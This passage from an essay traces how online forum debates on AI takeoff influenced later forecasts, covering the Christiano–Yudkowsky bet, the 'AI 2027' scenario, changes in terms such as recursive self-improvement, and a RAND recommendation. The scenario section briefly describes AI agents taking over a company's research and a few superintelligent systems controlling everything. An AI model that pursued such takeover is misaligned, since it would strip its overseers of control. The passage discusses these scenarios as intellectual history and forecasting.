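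Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to settle their disagreement about takeoff with a bet on the next five years, but they spent most of the conversation failing to find one. Christiano expected steady growth throughout, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden end, after which nobody could collect on a bet. Some months later they agreed to bet on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Yudkowsky's better forecast there was only slight evidence for his view of takeoff.

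The debate moved some readers toward Yudkowsky's view. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, fell by about four points to 69 percent. In a small survey using a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7. Alexander, however, thought Christiano had the better case, because nothing in the record so far required a sudden jump.

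### Scenarios and models of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an American company whose AI agents take over its research. In the story, the company has a superhuman AI programmer in March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. This takeoff of about nine months counts as hard by LessWrong's standard and moderate by Bostrom's.

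The evidence linking *AI 2027* to the forums is strong. Alexander was one of its writers, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and written for years on LessWrong. Kokotajlo had also named Yudkowsky as one of the ten people most worth deferring to about AI, which is close to saying that Yudkowsky influenced him. In the plot, the United States and China race each other, China steals a model, and both sides take greater risks as the end approaches. Vinge had described nearly the same race in 1998, but the similarity may be a coincidence, since such a race is easy to imagine during a real rivalry.

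"AI 2027" keeps Yudkowsky's feedback loop but replaces his single program in a basement with hundreds of thousands of AI workers running in enormous data centres, so progress depends on chips and electricity. In 2025 Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo about a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems control everything, an outcome between Yudkowsky's single winner and Hanson's economy of many competitors.

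Forecasters have also replaced "human-level AI" with narrower milestones. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such forecasts, reports that the AI Futures Project now predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can take over an AI laboratory's programming from its staff. In April 2026 Kokotajlo expected one in 2028. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Hayes and Bundy refused to give dates because the targets were vague. Some forecasters have now solved that problem, while others still ignore it.

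The vocabulary has changed as follows:

| Term | Usual meaning before 2015 | Meaning in recent work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, and intelligence shoots up | The same | Kept |
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI redesigns itself | Any use of AI to improve AI, even if people do nearly all the work | Widened |
| Slow or soft takeoff | Years to a century | A four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling | Redefined |
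| Human-level AI | A machine that can do everything a person can | Often a single job, such as programming for an AI laboratory | Divided |
| Singularity | Superhuman minds, sudden change or unpredictability | A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date | Narrowed |
| Seed AI | A small program, below human level, that rewrites itself | Hardly used | Dropped |

Ord gives the recent meanings of "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement", crediting the second to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. His paper is a clear case of the earlier arguments reaching a later researcher through citation. He takes the old question seriously but shows that some of the old mathematics requires rounds of improvement that shrink towards zero.

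"Recursive self-improvement" now has a broader meaning that includes programmers using AI to write code for new AI. In this sense, it has already begun. People who hear that it has begun may conclude that Yudkowsky's prediction has come true, although he was talking about a machine that needs no human help.

Government advisers have also taken up the question. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, identify three main points on which forecasters disagree: whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast takeoff would be, and how fast society would adopt AGI. They recommend that laboratories track how much of their research AI does. If the share passes 50 percent, they think governments should revise any plans that assume AGI is a long way off. Tracking this share would let governments watch for Good's feedback loop without first deciding whether he was right about where it leads.

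### The case against a strong influence

Most of these examples involve founders, funders and people who study AI's effects. Far more researchers developed deep learning without taking part in the debates. Legg made this point in 2009, when a reader told him about long quarrels on a mailing list for AGI researchers. Legg, who did not read the list, answered that few AGI researchers argued on the internet and that most of those he knew avoided mentioning AGI even in their papers, because colleagues might take them for cranks.

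Most researchers changed their minds more because of new results than because of old arguments such as Moravec's, which was already available in 1998. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, expected human-level AI to take another thirty to fifty years or more. In 2023 he left Google and explained that he no longer believed this, mainly because of what the new language models could do. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who knows the forums well, treats GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil had been right about computing power.

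The surveys by Grace and her colleagues support the same conclusion. Bostrom's book had been out for two years when the 2016 survey took place, and the forums' arguments became much better known over the next six years. Researchers' estimated date for advanced AI hardly changed during that time, and it became much earlier only after ChatGPT was released.

Investors also responded to results. Google became interested in DeepMind after Google co-founder Larry Page saw a program learn to play Atari games. After their success in image recognition, Hinton and two students auctioned their services, and the bidding reached $44 million, about twenty times what Thiel had put into DeepMind.

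The forums could still have had a large effect through a few people. DeepMind produced the Atari program with money that Yudkowsky had helped it find, and Altman says Yudkowsky helped inspire OpenAI, which built GPT-3 and ChatGPT. So some of the results that persuaded researchers came from companies with roots in the debates. But the technical advances behind those results, including the University of Toronto's 2012 image-recognition network and Google's transformer, did not depend on ideas from the mailing lists.
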